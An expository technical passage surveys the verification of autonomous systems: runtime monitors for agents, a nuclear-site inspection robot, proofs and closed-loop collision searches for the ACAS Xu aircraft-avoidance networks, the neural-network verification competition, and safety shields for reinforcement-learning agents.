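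The monitor adds little running time, about half a millisecond per event in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021). The paper also tests the method on a simulation of NASA's Curiosity rover patrolling four points on Mars. The checker ran out of memory when every combination of perceptions was allowed. With added assumptions, such as that the camera mast is never both open and closed, it finished in 51 seconds after exploring 10,438 states. Because the checker could not complete a proof for the rover without assumptions, detecting when they were broken mattered more.

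In the cruise-control simulation, the monitor only recorded the problem, and a warning can come too late to act on, as on the slippery warehouse floor. The monitor also relies on the same perceptions as the agent, so it can detect a faulty sensor only when the fault produces a combination that the assumptions exclude. If the sensors wrongly indicate that it is safe to accelerate and the driver then accelerates, the monitor records no problem because the assumptions allow that combination. It would also fail to detect an oncoming aircraft that the sensors had missed.

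### A robot for nuclear sites

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) later extended the same method from simulations to a physical robot, a four-wheeled machine that inspects nuclear storage areas. Unverified software plans the robot's route, while a separate agent monitors a laser range sensor and stops the robot if an obstacle comes within 5 centimetres. This agent has only one plan, so it is small enough to check completely. The paper proves that whenever the agent believes the robot is too close to something, it eventually believes the robot has stopped. It also uses another tool to prove that a stop request always overrides the route planner in a model of the code that forwards commands to the wheels.

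The written requirement was that the robot must stop immediately, but the model checker cannot express time limits, so the proved property requires only that it stop "eventually". A robot that stopped a minute after hitting a barrel would satisfy that property. The plan also adds the belief "stopped" right after sending the stop command, whether or not the wheels have responded. Stopping distance matters too, because with the warehouse robot's reaction time and brakes, a machine could stop within 5 centimetres only if it was moving slower than about 0.19 metres per second.

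Tests covered some of what the proof left out. In a laboratory, Benjumea and colleagues moved cones and barrels into unexpected places, sometimes while the robot was driving, and the robot stopped every time. In simulation, the agent had to intervene so often that the researchers adjusted the route planner, and the agent still had to intervene several times afterward. In this prototype, the agent and the route planner share a sensor and a computer, so one fault could disable both. The researchers intend to separate the two in a final version.

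### Missing code and a missing world

The Remote Agent check covered only part of the code, whereas the aircraft check covered the whole decision program but left out the world around it. The 1997 model partly shared this second limitation, because it represented the spacecraft only through entries in a database. If a valve had jammed while the database still listed it as working, this would not have violated either property.

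Engineers can check code that was left out of an earlier check if they have the time and the tools. The main difficulty is keeping up, since every new piece of code needs a new check. Running the checker on the program itself, as Fisher, Dennis and Webster do, takes less work because nobody has to rebuild a model by hand. However, more proofs about the agent's choices will not show how often its sensors miss an aircraft. Engineers have to measure that, and repeat the measurements as the weather and the traffic change.

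The two systems also differ in what can happen after a failure. Deep Space 1 was in no immediate danger when Remote Agent froze, and its engineers had hours to investigate before they switched it off. An aircraft on a collision course may have only seconds, and switching off its agent would leave nothing to turn it away from the other aircraft. The fallback must also be able to avoid a collision, so it needs its own safety check.

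## Proving properties of a neural network that steers aircraft apart

Large commercial aircraft carry a separate system for avoiding collisions at the last moment, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. Its intended successor, ACAS X, includes ACAS Xu, a version that advises uncrewed aircraft to turn left or right. Researchers compressed an early version of the ACAS Xu rules into a set of small neural networks, which became a standard test case for proving properties of neural networks. Verification programs have since proved many statements about the networks' individual outputs, but a later study found that the same networks can steer an aircraft into a collision. The networks were a research prototype, not the fielded system, so the collisions are evidence about the method of checking rather than about aircraft in service.

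### From a lookup table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS Xu calculated the best advice for a very large number of situations in advance and stored it in a table. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table could be replaced by 45 neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes in total.

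The system runs once a second and receives seven numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine steps for the vertical time has its own network. That network takes the other five numbers and calculates a score for each advisory: clear of conflict, or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to either side. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

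Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers. A unit adds up the values from the layer before it, each multiplied by a fixed weight, and applies a ReLU function, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A unit is therefore either active, passing its sum on, or inactive. Engineers had tested earlier designs in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the inputs vary continuously, and a network can behave differently between two tested points.

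### A two-unit network by hand

Katz and colleagues explain their method with a network that has one input x, two units and one output y:

first unit = max(0, x)

second unit = max(0, −x)

y = first unit + second unit

The output y is the absolute value of x. Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. A verifier does this by searching for a counterexample, an x in that range with y above 1.

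The quickest approach is to calculate bounds. Each unit outputs something between 0 and 1, so y is between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it ignores that the two units can't both be large at once. The verifier can do better by splitting the problem according to whether the first unit is active.

| Case | What follows | Largest possible y |
| --- | --- | --- |
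| First unit active (x ≥ 0) | The second unit's sum, −x, is not positive, so it outputs 0 and y = x | 1 |
| First unit inactive (x ≤ 0) | The first unit outputs 0, so y = −x | 1 |

The output y cannot exceed 1 in either case, which proves the property for infinitely many inputs. Within each case the network is a linear function, which standard algorithms handle well. Splitting on the first unit also determined the state of the second, so there were only two cases to check instead of four. A network with n units can have 2^n cases. For the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network that is about 2 × 10^90, so a practical verifier can check only a tiny fraction of them individually.

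### Repairing values before splitting

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. It treats the sum entering each unit and the value leaving it as separate variables, and lets them disagree with the ReLU rule for a while. Katz and colleagues use it to find out whether the two-unit network can produce a y between 0.5 and 1 from an x between 0 and 1:

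1. All values start at 0. Since y must be at least 0.5, the algorithm raises it to 0.5.
2. Now y no longer equals the sum of the two units, so the algorithm raises the first unit's output to 0.5.
3. The first unit now outputs 0.5 although the sum entering it is 0, which breaks the ReLU rule. The algorithm raises that sum to 0.5.
4. The sum has to equal x, so x also becomes 0.5. The second unit's sum becomes −0.5 and its output stays at 0, as the rule requires.

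Every condition now holds, so x = 0.5 is a solution, and the algorithm never had to split. In the experiments it split on a unit only after repairing it five times. It also kept tightening the bounds on every variable, and after it had split on about a tenth of the units, these bounds often determined the state of all the others. Reluplex answered each of eight simple questions about two of the networks within 93 seconds. The best of the five general-purpose solvers answered three, with four hours allowed for each.

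These shortcuts can't always work, because the problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network once, but finding one can be as hard as solving any other problem whose answers are easy to check. Every verifier in use can take exponentially long on some networks.

The proof translates a well-known logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each containing three true-or-false variables or their negations, and the task is to make at least one entry in every clause true. If 1 means true and 0 means false, a single ReLU unit can evaluate a clause with entries q1, q2 and q3:

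clause = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3))

This gives 0 if all three entries are 0, and 1 otherwise. A negated variable enters as 1 − x. The n clauses add up to n only if every clause is true, so a fast way to determine whether the network's output can reach n would also solve the puzzle fast. The network's inputs can lie between 0 and 1, so the construction needs extra outputs that rule out such values. One that works is x − max(0, 2x − 1), which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. (The expression printed in the paper for this step also admits 0.5, but the substitution repairs the proof.)

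Worst cases may be rare in practice. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe an annual contest between verifiers that included 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables each. Four verifiers solved all 100 cases.

### Ten properties and their results

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks. Some apply to most of the 45 networks and others to only one.

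| No. | Situation | Required output | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The intruder is distant and much slower | The score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | Holds for 41 networks, unresolved for 4 |
| 2 | Same as 1 | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Holds for 1 network, broken by 35 |
| 3 | The intruder is straight ahead and approaching | Not "clear of conflict" | Holds for all 42 |
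| 4 | The intruder is straight ahead and flying away, but more slowly | Not "clear of conflict" | Holds for all 42 |
| 5 | The intruder is near and approaching from the left | Strong right | Holds |
| 6 | The intruder is sufficiently far away | "Clear of conflict" | Holds |
| 7 | Vertical separation is large | No strong turn | Unresolved |
| 8 | Vertical separation is large and the last advisory was weak left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | Broken |
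| 9 | An intruder is nearby and the last advisory was weak right | Strong left | Holds |
| 10 | The intruder is far away | "Clear of conflict" | Holds |

The two properties failed for different reasons. The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault, an input for which the network's output differed from the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The team decided that the failures of property 2 were acceptable because the property was stricter than necessary. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so if an aircraft is already turning, "clear of conflict" may get the worst score even when the intruder is far away.

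The team also tested whether small changes to an input could change the advisory. Around three of five chosen inputs, no change of up to 0.1 in any input value changed it. Around the other two, the limit was between 0.025 and 0.05. This property, called local robustness, now makes up much of the competition.

Proofs have become much faster since 2017. Reluplex needed about 110 hours for the 41 successful proofs of property 1. The 2026 competition posed 186 questions, checking properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and each of the other six properties once, and allowed 116 seconds for each question. Three tools answered every question, finding that the property held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

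### Why these proofs did not establish safety

A correct proof of property 3 does little to show that an aircraft is safe. The property covers intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and almost directly ahead, with each aircraft flying towards the other at 960 feet per second or more, so the gap closes at over 1,900 feet per second. If they are at the same height, they come within 500 feet of each other in less than 0.7 seconds, before the system runs again. The network satisfies the property by advising a turn, but this advice comes far too late to keep them 500 feet apart, because even a strong turn moves the aircraft sideways by only about 30 feet in its first second.

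All ten properties are open-loop, meaning that each concerns a single output of the controller. But whether two aircraft collide depends on the whole sequence of advisories. Each advisory changes the aircraft's path and therefore the next input, and it also determines which of the 45 networks runs next. A closed-loop check has to follow the controller and the aircraft together throughout an encounter.

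Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted such a check for the full range of conditions for which the networks were trained. They modelled the surroundings as favourably as possible: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory immediately and exactly, both speeds are constant, and the intruder flies in a straight line. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about ten nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active, and counts as a collision if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. A proof under these assumptions would leave out many real difficulties, but a collision under them could not be due to bad sensors or a slow response.

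### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to a network, which left a finite number of possible inputs. The search can then run the network on each grid point it needs, without analysing the inside of the network. This works for a network of any size or design, as long as it has few input variables.

They began with all possible collisions and worked back in time. On the first grid, with steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, the collisions fall into the following number of regions:

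4 positions × 11 own speeds × 12 intruder speeds × 240 headings × 5 last advisories × 2 types of vertical motion = 1,267,200

The two types of vertical motion are level flight, in which both aircraft stay at the same height, and flight in which their vertical separation runs out during the encounter. For each region, the search proceeds as follows:

1. It calculates exactly where both aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the last advisory.
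2. It runs the networks that could have been in use at that moment on every grid point in this earlier region.
3. It keeps only the grid points for which a network really issues that advisory, because the others could not have led to this collision.
4. It repeats these steps from the points that remain.

If no points remain, the collision in question cannot happen in the rounded system. If the search reaches a point where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found a path from a normal start to a collision. Since rounding can create collisions that the original networks would avoid, Bak and Tran replay each path without rounding. If the replay doesn't end in a collision, they make the grid finer and search again. They prove that this process eventually either proves the rounded system safe or finds a collision in the original one.

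It produced a collision in the original system, usually in less than a minute. In one encounter, the system's own aircraft flew at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range and kept the aircraft turning, but 56 seconds later the two aircraft were 309 feet apart. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might have prevented the collision.

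In a second, more worrying encounter, the intruder approached from behind at 1,100 feet per second, while the system's own aircraft flew at 114 feet per second and was already moving away from the intruder's path. If neither had turned, they would have passed about 4,300 feet apart. The system first indicated no conflict, then advised right turns for almost a minute, which brought the aircraft back into the intruder's path and within 254 feet of it.

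Safety studies often compare the number of near-collisions with and without an avoidance system. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not have happened without it. If it prevents a hundred collisions and causes five, the total improves, but the system still violates a rule that it must never cause a collision.

### Narrowing the conditions until a proof succeeds

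Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the system's own aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With this restriction and a finer grid, the search found no path to a collision. This proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes.

For speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the proof failed, and further refinement revealed a collision in the original system at 964.1 feet per second. The aircraft started at different heights, with 75 seconds until they lost vertical separation. When that time ran out, they were 498.5 feet apart, just under the 500-foot limit. In level flight, the rounded system was safe in this speed range too.

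Restricting the intruder's speed instead did not lead to a proof. One collision involved an intruder flying at only 390 feet per second. Seconds before the collision, the intruder's direction crossed the point directly behind the aircraft, where the input jumps from −180 to 180 degrees even though the aircraft have barely moved. The advisory changed from weak left to strong right at that moment. Bak and Tran consider the jump in the input the likely cause.

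The successful proof covers only narrow operating conditions. It assumes a speed of 1,000 feet per second (about 1,100 kilometres per hour), which is faster than airliners cruise, so it would not help the operator of a slow inspection drone. It also applies only to the system with rounded inputs. Developers could make the proof apply to the real system by adding the rounding step, but the system's advice would be slightly worse. The networks would then behave like a lookup table again, without needing the memory to store one.

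The search is also limited because it checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft that approach head-on at 1,200 feet per second each are within 500 feet of each other for only about 0.4 seconds, so they could pass through this forbidden zone between two checks. Bak and Tran describe ways to extend the method to continuous time, but the published proof does not include them.

Fixing the speeds makes the task much easier. For an aircraft flying at 200 feet per second and an intruder at 185, Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe in about a minute. An earlier team needed 227 hours of processor time to prove a simpler collision-avoidance system safe at the same speeds.

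### What random simulation finds

Bak and Tran also tested how many of these failures ordinary simulation would have found. They simulated 1.5 million random encounters under the same ideal assumptions and repeated this 100 times for each type of vertical motion.

| | Level flight | Changing vertical separation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average collisions per 1.5 million runs | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest own aircraft in any simulated collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
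| Fastest own aircraft in a collision found by backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

A single batch would therefore have shown that the system could fail in level flight. With changing vertical separation, about 93% of batches would contain no collisions, so a team that ran only one could easily conclude that the networks were safe there. Even 150 million runs produced no collisions at the higher speeds, so anyone who used those runs to choose safe operating conditions would have set the minimum speed far too low.

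The simulated encounters were spread evenly over all starting angles and speeds, unlike real traffic, so these figures do not estimate how often real aircraft would collide. Earlier simulations used more realistic traffic and included sensor errors. That gives a better estimate of risk, but makes it harder to tell whether the networks or the errors caused a given collision.

### Turning intruders, sensor errors and delays

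In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (2023), Sheikhi and Bak propose a series of harder tests that remove the favourable assumptions. Intruders may turn, positions may be wrong by 100 feet, a weak turn may be anything from 1.3 to 1.7 degrees per second, and the aircraft may respond up to a quarter of a second late.

They simulated the first of these changes. With all speeds and headings chosen at random, about 8 in a million level encounters ended in a collision when the intruder flew straight. When it turned at a constant rate, the figure rose to between about 410 and 600 in a million, depending on the turn. The ratio is rough because the straight-flight figure is based on very few collisions, but assuming straight flight clearly leaves out most of the danger.

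As with the people around the warehouse robot, a proof has to include limits on what intruders can do, because a faster aircraft that keeps turning towards its target will eventually reach it. Checking takes a lot of computation if the limits are mild. An intruder that can choose between five turn rates every second has about 10^42 possible paths in a minute, so a verifier has to treat most of them together. Sheikhi and Bak judged in 2023 that existing tools could not fully verify the system even with a straight-flying intruder and perfect sensors.

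### Rounding errors inside the verifier

A proof can also fail because computers normally store numbers in floating point, a format with a limited number of digits. With about 16 digits, adding 1 to 10^16 changes nothing, so (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. A verifier that adds numbers in a different order from the installed network can therefore prove a property of a slightly different function.

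Reluplex uses floating point because exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculates its equations if the error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee that they are correct.

The problem also affects the competition. In earlier years, the organizers accepted counterexamples that broke a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another refute it, and both be right under the rules. Since 2026, a counterexample counts against another tool's proof only if it meets every condition with no tolerance when the organizers run the network on a fixed software version. Ladner and colleagues admit that borderline cases still depend on that choice of software.

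Verifiers also contain ordinary programming errors. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one such answer, on a set of questions with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool.

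False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples, because they are caught only if another tool finds a violation. One tool reported proofs for all 200 questions about a type of image network, where the winner proved 123. The scoring can't show whether this was a real advance or an error, because the people who set the questions had removed most cases with known counterexamples. The organizers want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check, but call this a longer-term goal.

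### How large a network can be verified

The field has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of questions. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets, and the winner answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part.

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000. The winner proved all 18 properties of VGG16, but each concerned small changes to one picture, in some cases to a single pixel. Property 7 of ACAS Xu is much broader, because it covers every direction, heading and speed for which its network was trained.

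A network's design matters as much as its size. The 200 questions mentioned above were about vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models. Transformers are hard to verify, so the developers made these unusually small, with at most 76,000 parameters. For a set of traffic-sign classifiers with up to 1.8 million parameters, no tool proved any properties, and the winning tool found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties.

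Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained this way that correctly label only about 57% of a standard set of small pictures. For about 35% of the pictures, a verifier could prove that the label was right and would stay right under small changes to the picture. Across six such networks, 5% of 60,000 verification questions remained unanswered after 1,000 seconds each.

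For large networks, verifiers can usually compute only bounds like the one in the two-unit example, where y was at most 2. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the leading verifiers as usually sound but incomplete. Such a verifier never proves a false property, barring errors in its arithmetic or code, but it may fail to prove a true one.

Verifiers can prove some closed-loop properties. In one set of questions in the competition, a single network combined a controller, a model of the machine it controls and a safety certificate. The certificate defines a set of safe states, and the verifier has to prove that one step from any state in the set always ends in the set. If so, the system stays in the set for any number of steps, so the verifier doesn't have to check whole encounters. Three tools answered all 12 questions, proving the certificate valid in six cases and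 finding a fault in the other six. These systems had only two to six state variables and at most about 4,000 parameters, and the proofs depend on the model of the machine being right.

Language models are far beyond this range. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can run a model but not use its structure may have to try every possible text up to the chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10^47 texts of ten pieces. Verifiers can work with a narrower set of inputs or a smaller part of the system. One set of competition questions used networks of about 4,000 parameters that classify sentences, for example to recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proofs cover only what happens after that. Of the 1,080 properties checked,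 418 held and 662 did not.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyses GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. It proves limits on how attention in one layer can change when the input changes slightly. Attention is the step that determines which earlier words influence the current one. The main experiments cover five sample inputs and the first two layers, and the proofs concern these internal values rather than the text the model produces.

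## Blocking unsafe actions while a learning agent's surroundings change

The aircraft networks had finished learning before anyone checked them. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually learns to choose the actions that earn more. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) explain in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that nobody can verify such an agent in advance, because its behaviour is still unknown and often partly random. A proof about the current version of the agent would not cover later versions. The agent may also have to try many unsafe actions before it learns that they are unsafe.

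A shield is a component that blocks or replaces any action it calculates to be unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) applied the idea to learning agents. The shield's calculation uses the property, a model of the surroundings, and what the agent observes and does, but not the agent's internal workings. Engineers can therefore prove the shield correct once, regardless of how large the agent's network is or how much it changes. The warehouse robot's braking rule is a simple shield.

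The main drawback is that someone has to supply at least a rough model of which actions are unsafe in which situations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* argues that this is unavoidable. Engineers usually write the model by hand, although Delgrange and others want agents to learn one in a form that a program can check.

### Removing states until only safe ones remain

A robot can be a metre from a drop and already moving too fast to stop. It has not broken any property yet, but it will, so the shield must keep it out of such states as well. For a finite model, the calculation works as follows:

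1. Start with all states that do not break the property.
2. Remove every state in which no action is certain to lead to a remaining state, whatever the surroundings do.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing more.
4. At run time, allow an action only if every state it could lead to is among those that remain.

The calculation always ends, because the model has a finite number of states and every pass except the last removes at least one. Each remaining state has an action that is guaranteed to lead to another remaining state, so an agent that starts in one of them can stay safe forever. From a removed state, the surroundings could force a violation. Könighofer and colleagues describe this as a game against the surroundings, in which the shield is the winning strategy that leaves the agent the most freedom.

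Suppose a warehouse robot drives towards the edge of a loading dock at 0 to 3 cells per step. At each step it keeps its speed or changes it by one, then moves as many cells as its new speed. The first pass removes three states: speed 2 with no cells left before the edge, and speed 3 with none or one left. In these states the robot would go over the edge even if it braked. The second pass removes speed 3 with two cells left, because braking would lead to speed 2 with no cells left, which the first pass removed. The third pass removes nothing.

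| Speed | Cells needed on a dry floor | Cells needed if the robot may slide one extra cell whenever it moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |

When the robot is at speed 2 with four cells left, the dry-floor shield lets it keep its speed or brake, but not speed up, because that would leave it at speed 3 with one cell left. If the model includes sliding, the robot may only brake, because keeping its speed could leave it at speed 2 with one cell left.

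*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes two ways to install a shield. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely, then replaces any unsafe action. A post-shield works with any learning algorithm, but it can distort learning because the agent sees the result of an action it did not choose.

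### Allowing a small risk

If every move near a drop carries some chance of a fall, the calculation above rules out all of them. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, introduced a shield that limits the risk instead. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of an action as the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible:

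risk of action a in state s = sum over next states s′ of (probability of s′ after a in s) × (lowest achievable risk from s′)

The shield allows the action if this risk is no higher than a chosen threshold. Pranger and Könighofer's example code uses a threshold of 5% over 15 steps. If no action passes, their shield allows the least risky one, so the agent can continue, but at a risk above 5%.

They tested the method on an agent crossing slippery tiles beside lava, where it had a 10% chance of slipping in the direction the tile tilted. Shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% kept the agent away from the lava, and it fell in only a few times during training. An agent without a shield also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but it kept falling in throughout training. Könighofer and colleagues describe a larger application, for which another team wrote 43 safety properties for 31 Atari games.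 Pranger and Könighofer's tool still lists every state individually, so it works only on small models.

A limit on the risk of each action can also permit a high total risk. If an agent takes a 4% risk at each of ten decisions, every decision stays under a 5% limit, but the chance of at least one violation is 34%. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving each run a single budget for the probability of a violation. The shield allows a choice only if the average risk of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is within the remaining budget.

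### A wet floor beside a drop

Suppose a robot can take a short path of 10 steps beside a drop, or a longer path away from it. Its shield allows at most a 5% risk of falling per trip. On a dry floor, engineers have measured a 0.4% chance per step of slipping over the edge. If the steps are independent, the risk on the short path is 1 − 0.996^10 = 3.9%, so the shield allows it.

Then a leak makes the floor wet and the chance rises to 2% per step. The risk is now 1 − 0.98^10 = 18.3%, but the shield still allows the path because its model uses the old number for a dry floor.

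| Chance of a slip per step | Risk over 10 steps | Longest path within the 5% limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4% | 3.9% | 12 steps |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 10 steps |
| 1% | 9.6% | 5 steps |
| 2% | 18.3% | 2 steps |

Engineers can instead build the shield for every slip chance from 0 to 2%. The shield then uses the short path's worst-case risk, 18.3%, and forbids that path even on a dry floor. If the longer path takes 40 steps and the floor is wet one day in fifty, the robot takes 30 unnecessary steps per trip on the other 49 days. A wider range protects against more changes, but it can also force the robot to take longer paths when nothing has changed.

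Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, describe another way shields can make an agent less useful. A shield that intervenes only at the last moment can leave a robot moving back and forth at the edge of the safe region, or stuck there without ever finishing its task. Their agent simulates several steps ahead, including the shield's interventions, and picks the best route the shield allows. In their grid-world tests, looking a few steps ahead could be enough to find the best path. The argument that this method finds the best behaviour relies on the surroundings staying the same, because the safety check does not anticipate later changes.

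Engineers have time to recalculate a shield when the agent's surroundings change slowly, because they can bound how fast its guarantee weakens, but not when the change is sudden, such as a burst pipe. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies reliance on a fixed model that is assumed to be correct as a key limitation of existing shields. Several research groups have therefore built shields that update their models during use.

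"Adaptive" often means that the shield learns about surroundings that are unknown but fixed. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, updates the model, the shield and the agent together, but assumes a static environment in which only the probabilities are unknown. Each measurement improves the estimate of those probabilities while the environment stays the same, but after a change, such as a leak onto the floor, the old measurements make the estimate worse.

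### Safety proofs with values filled in during use

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, prove in advance that a shield is safe for a family of possible surroundings. The proof contains unknown quantities, and the shield calculates limits on them from measurements while the agent operates.

The main example is a train that must stop before a certain point. A train travelling at speed v that can brake at rate b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. The shield lets the train accelerate only if, after accelerating until the next decision, it could still stop in time. The braking rate is uncertain, so the shield has to use the lowest rate consistent with its measurements. At 20 metres per second, a guaranteed rate of 0.5 metres per second squared gives a stopping distance of 400 metres. If measurements raise the guaranteed rate to 0.8, the distance falls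 to 250 metres, and the train can start braking 150 metres later.

Averaging n noisy measurements reduces the noise by a factor of √n. On a track with an unknown slope, however, each measurement comes from a different place. Feng and colleagues assume that the slope's effect on acceleration changes by at most k per metre, so its value 100 metres back can differ from the current one by up to 100k. Including older measurements reduces the noise but increases the error from the changing slope. The best balance depends on the track, and the agent learns it from experience.

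Every new limit has a small chance of being wrong, and the shield subtracts that chance from a fixed safety budget. When the budget runs out, the shield stops updating its limits and keeps using the last ones. The agent chooses which measurements to combine without seeing their values. Otherwise, it could pick the few that happened to justify faster driving.

Feng and colleagues compared this shield in simulation with a fixed shield and with no shield. The first three columns of numbers show the average reward after training.

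| Task | No shield | Fixed shield | Adaptive shield | Crashes during training without a shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train carrying goods over one hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on irregular tracks, with low measurement noise | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Neither shield allowed a crash in any task, and the adaptive shield recovered much of the reward that the fixed one lost. In the aircraft task, an intruder that doesn't follow the collision-avoidance rules must be treated as hostile. The fixed shield must always guard against a hostile intruder, but the adaptive shield permits gentler manoeuvres once there is evidence that the intruder is following the rules.

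The guarantee holds only if the real surroundings fit the written description, including the equations of motion, the type of measurement noise and the limit k. The limits on quantities assumed to be fixed, such as the braking rate, can only tighten during a run. That is correct if the quantity stays constant, but if rain reduces the braking rate from 0.8 to 0.6 halfway through, the shield keeps using 0.8. The train may then start braking 250 metres before the stopping point when it needs 333. A track that steepens faster than k allows causes a similar error.

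Changes between runs are easier to handle because the shield can discard its estimates and start again. Feng and colleagues do this in three of their four tasks, allowing a failure probability of at most one in ten million per run. Over 4,000 runs, the probability of any failure is at most 0.04%.

The method also requires a proof that at least one safe action exists in every state it covers. For the train, that action is full braking. If any state lacks a safe action, the proof fails and engineers find out before release. Writing the proofs takes expertise, but in these examples 27 of the 32 statements needed little or no human help, and an experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour.

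### Shields for a set of learned models

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues start from data instead of equations. They sample what happens after each action in each state and, for each possible outcome, calculate a range that contains its true probability with high confidence. They then build a shield that meets the safety limit even if every probability takes the worst value in its range.

Suppose engineers measure how often the robot slips at a safe distance from the drop and find 4 slips in 1,000 steps. A standard 95% interval for the slip chance runs from 0.11% to 1.02%. The worst-case risk over 10 steps is 9.7%, so the shield blocks the short path. If they instead find 80 slips in 20,000 steps, the estimate is still 0.4%, but the interval narrows to between 0.32% and 0.50%. The worst-case risk is now 4.9%, so the shield allows the path.

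Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on two versions each of three simulated tasks, including a Pac-Man game, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per action. They compared it with shields that used only the single best estimate of each probability. Agents with those shields often earned high rewards, but with small and moderate samples they frequently failed to meet the required level of safety. The shields built on ranges met it wherever the researchers could build them, but with too few samples the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could. Rewards rose as the samples grew and approached those of an agent whose shield used the true probabilities.

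Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes. Even if none had a violation, that would rule out only violation rates above about 18% (with 95% confidence), so most of the support for a strict limit comes from the proof. The proof's guarantee applies only if the ranges contain the true probabilities. The researchers chose an overall confidence of 95%, so the ranges may miss a true probability in up to one case in twenty.

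This method handles change well as long as the probabilities stay within their ranges. The proof assumes that an opponent can choose new probabilities from those ranges after every step, so even a sudden change is harmless. However, the ranges describe uncertainty about the conditions in which the data were collected, and they shrink as the data accumulate. After 1,000 steps on a dry floor, the shield would still be safe if the slip chance rose to 1%, but after 20,000 it is safe only up to 0.5%. More data therefore make the shield more useful on that floor but less tolerant of a different one. A designer who expects leaks has to widen the range or include measurements from wet floors.

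Sampling also cannot prove that an event is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume either that the list of possible outcomes is known or that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability. A forklift that starts using a pedestrian aisle could break both assumptions. The missing-fallback problem, by contrast, appears before the agent starts. If no behaviour is safe enough for every model in the set, the researchers cannot build a shield, and the agent should not run.

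### Returning to a backup controller

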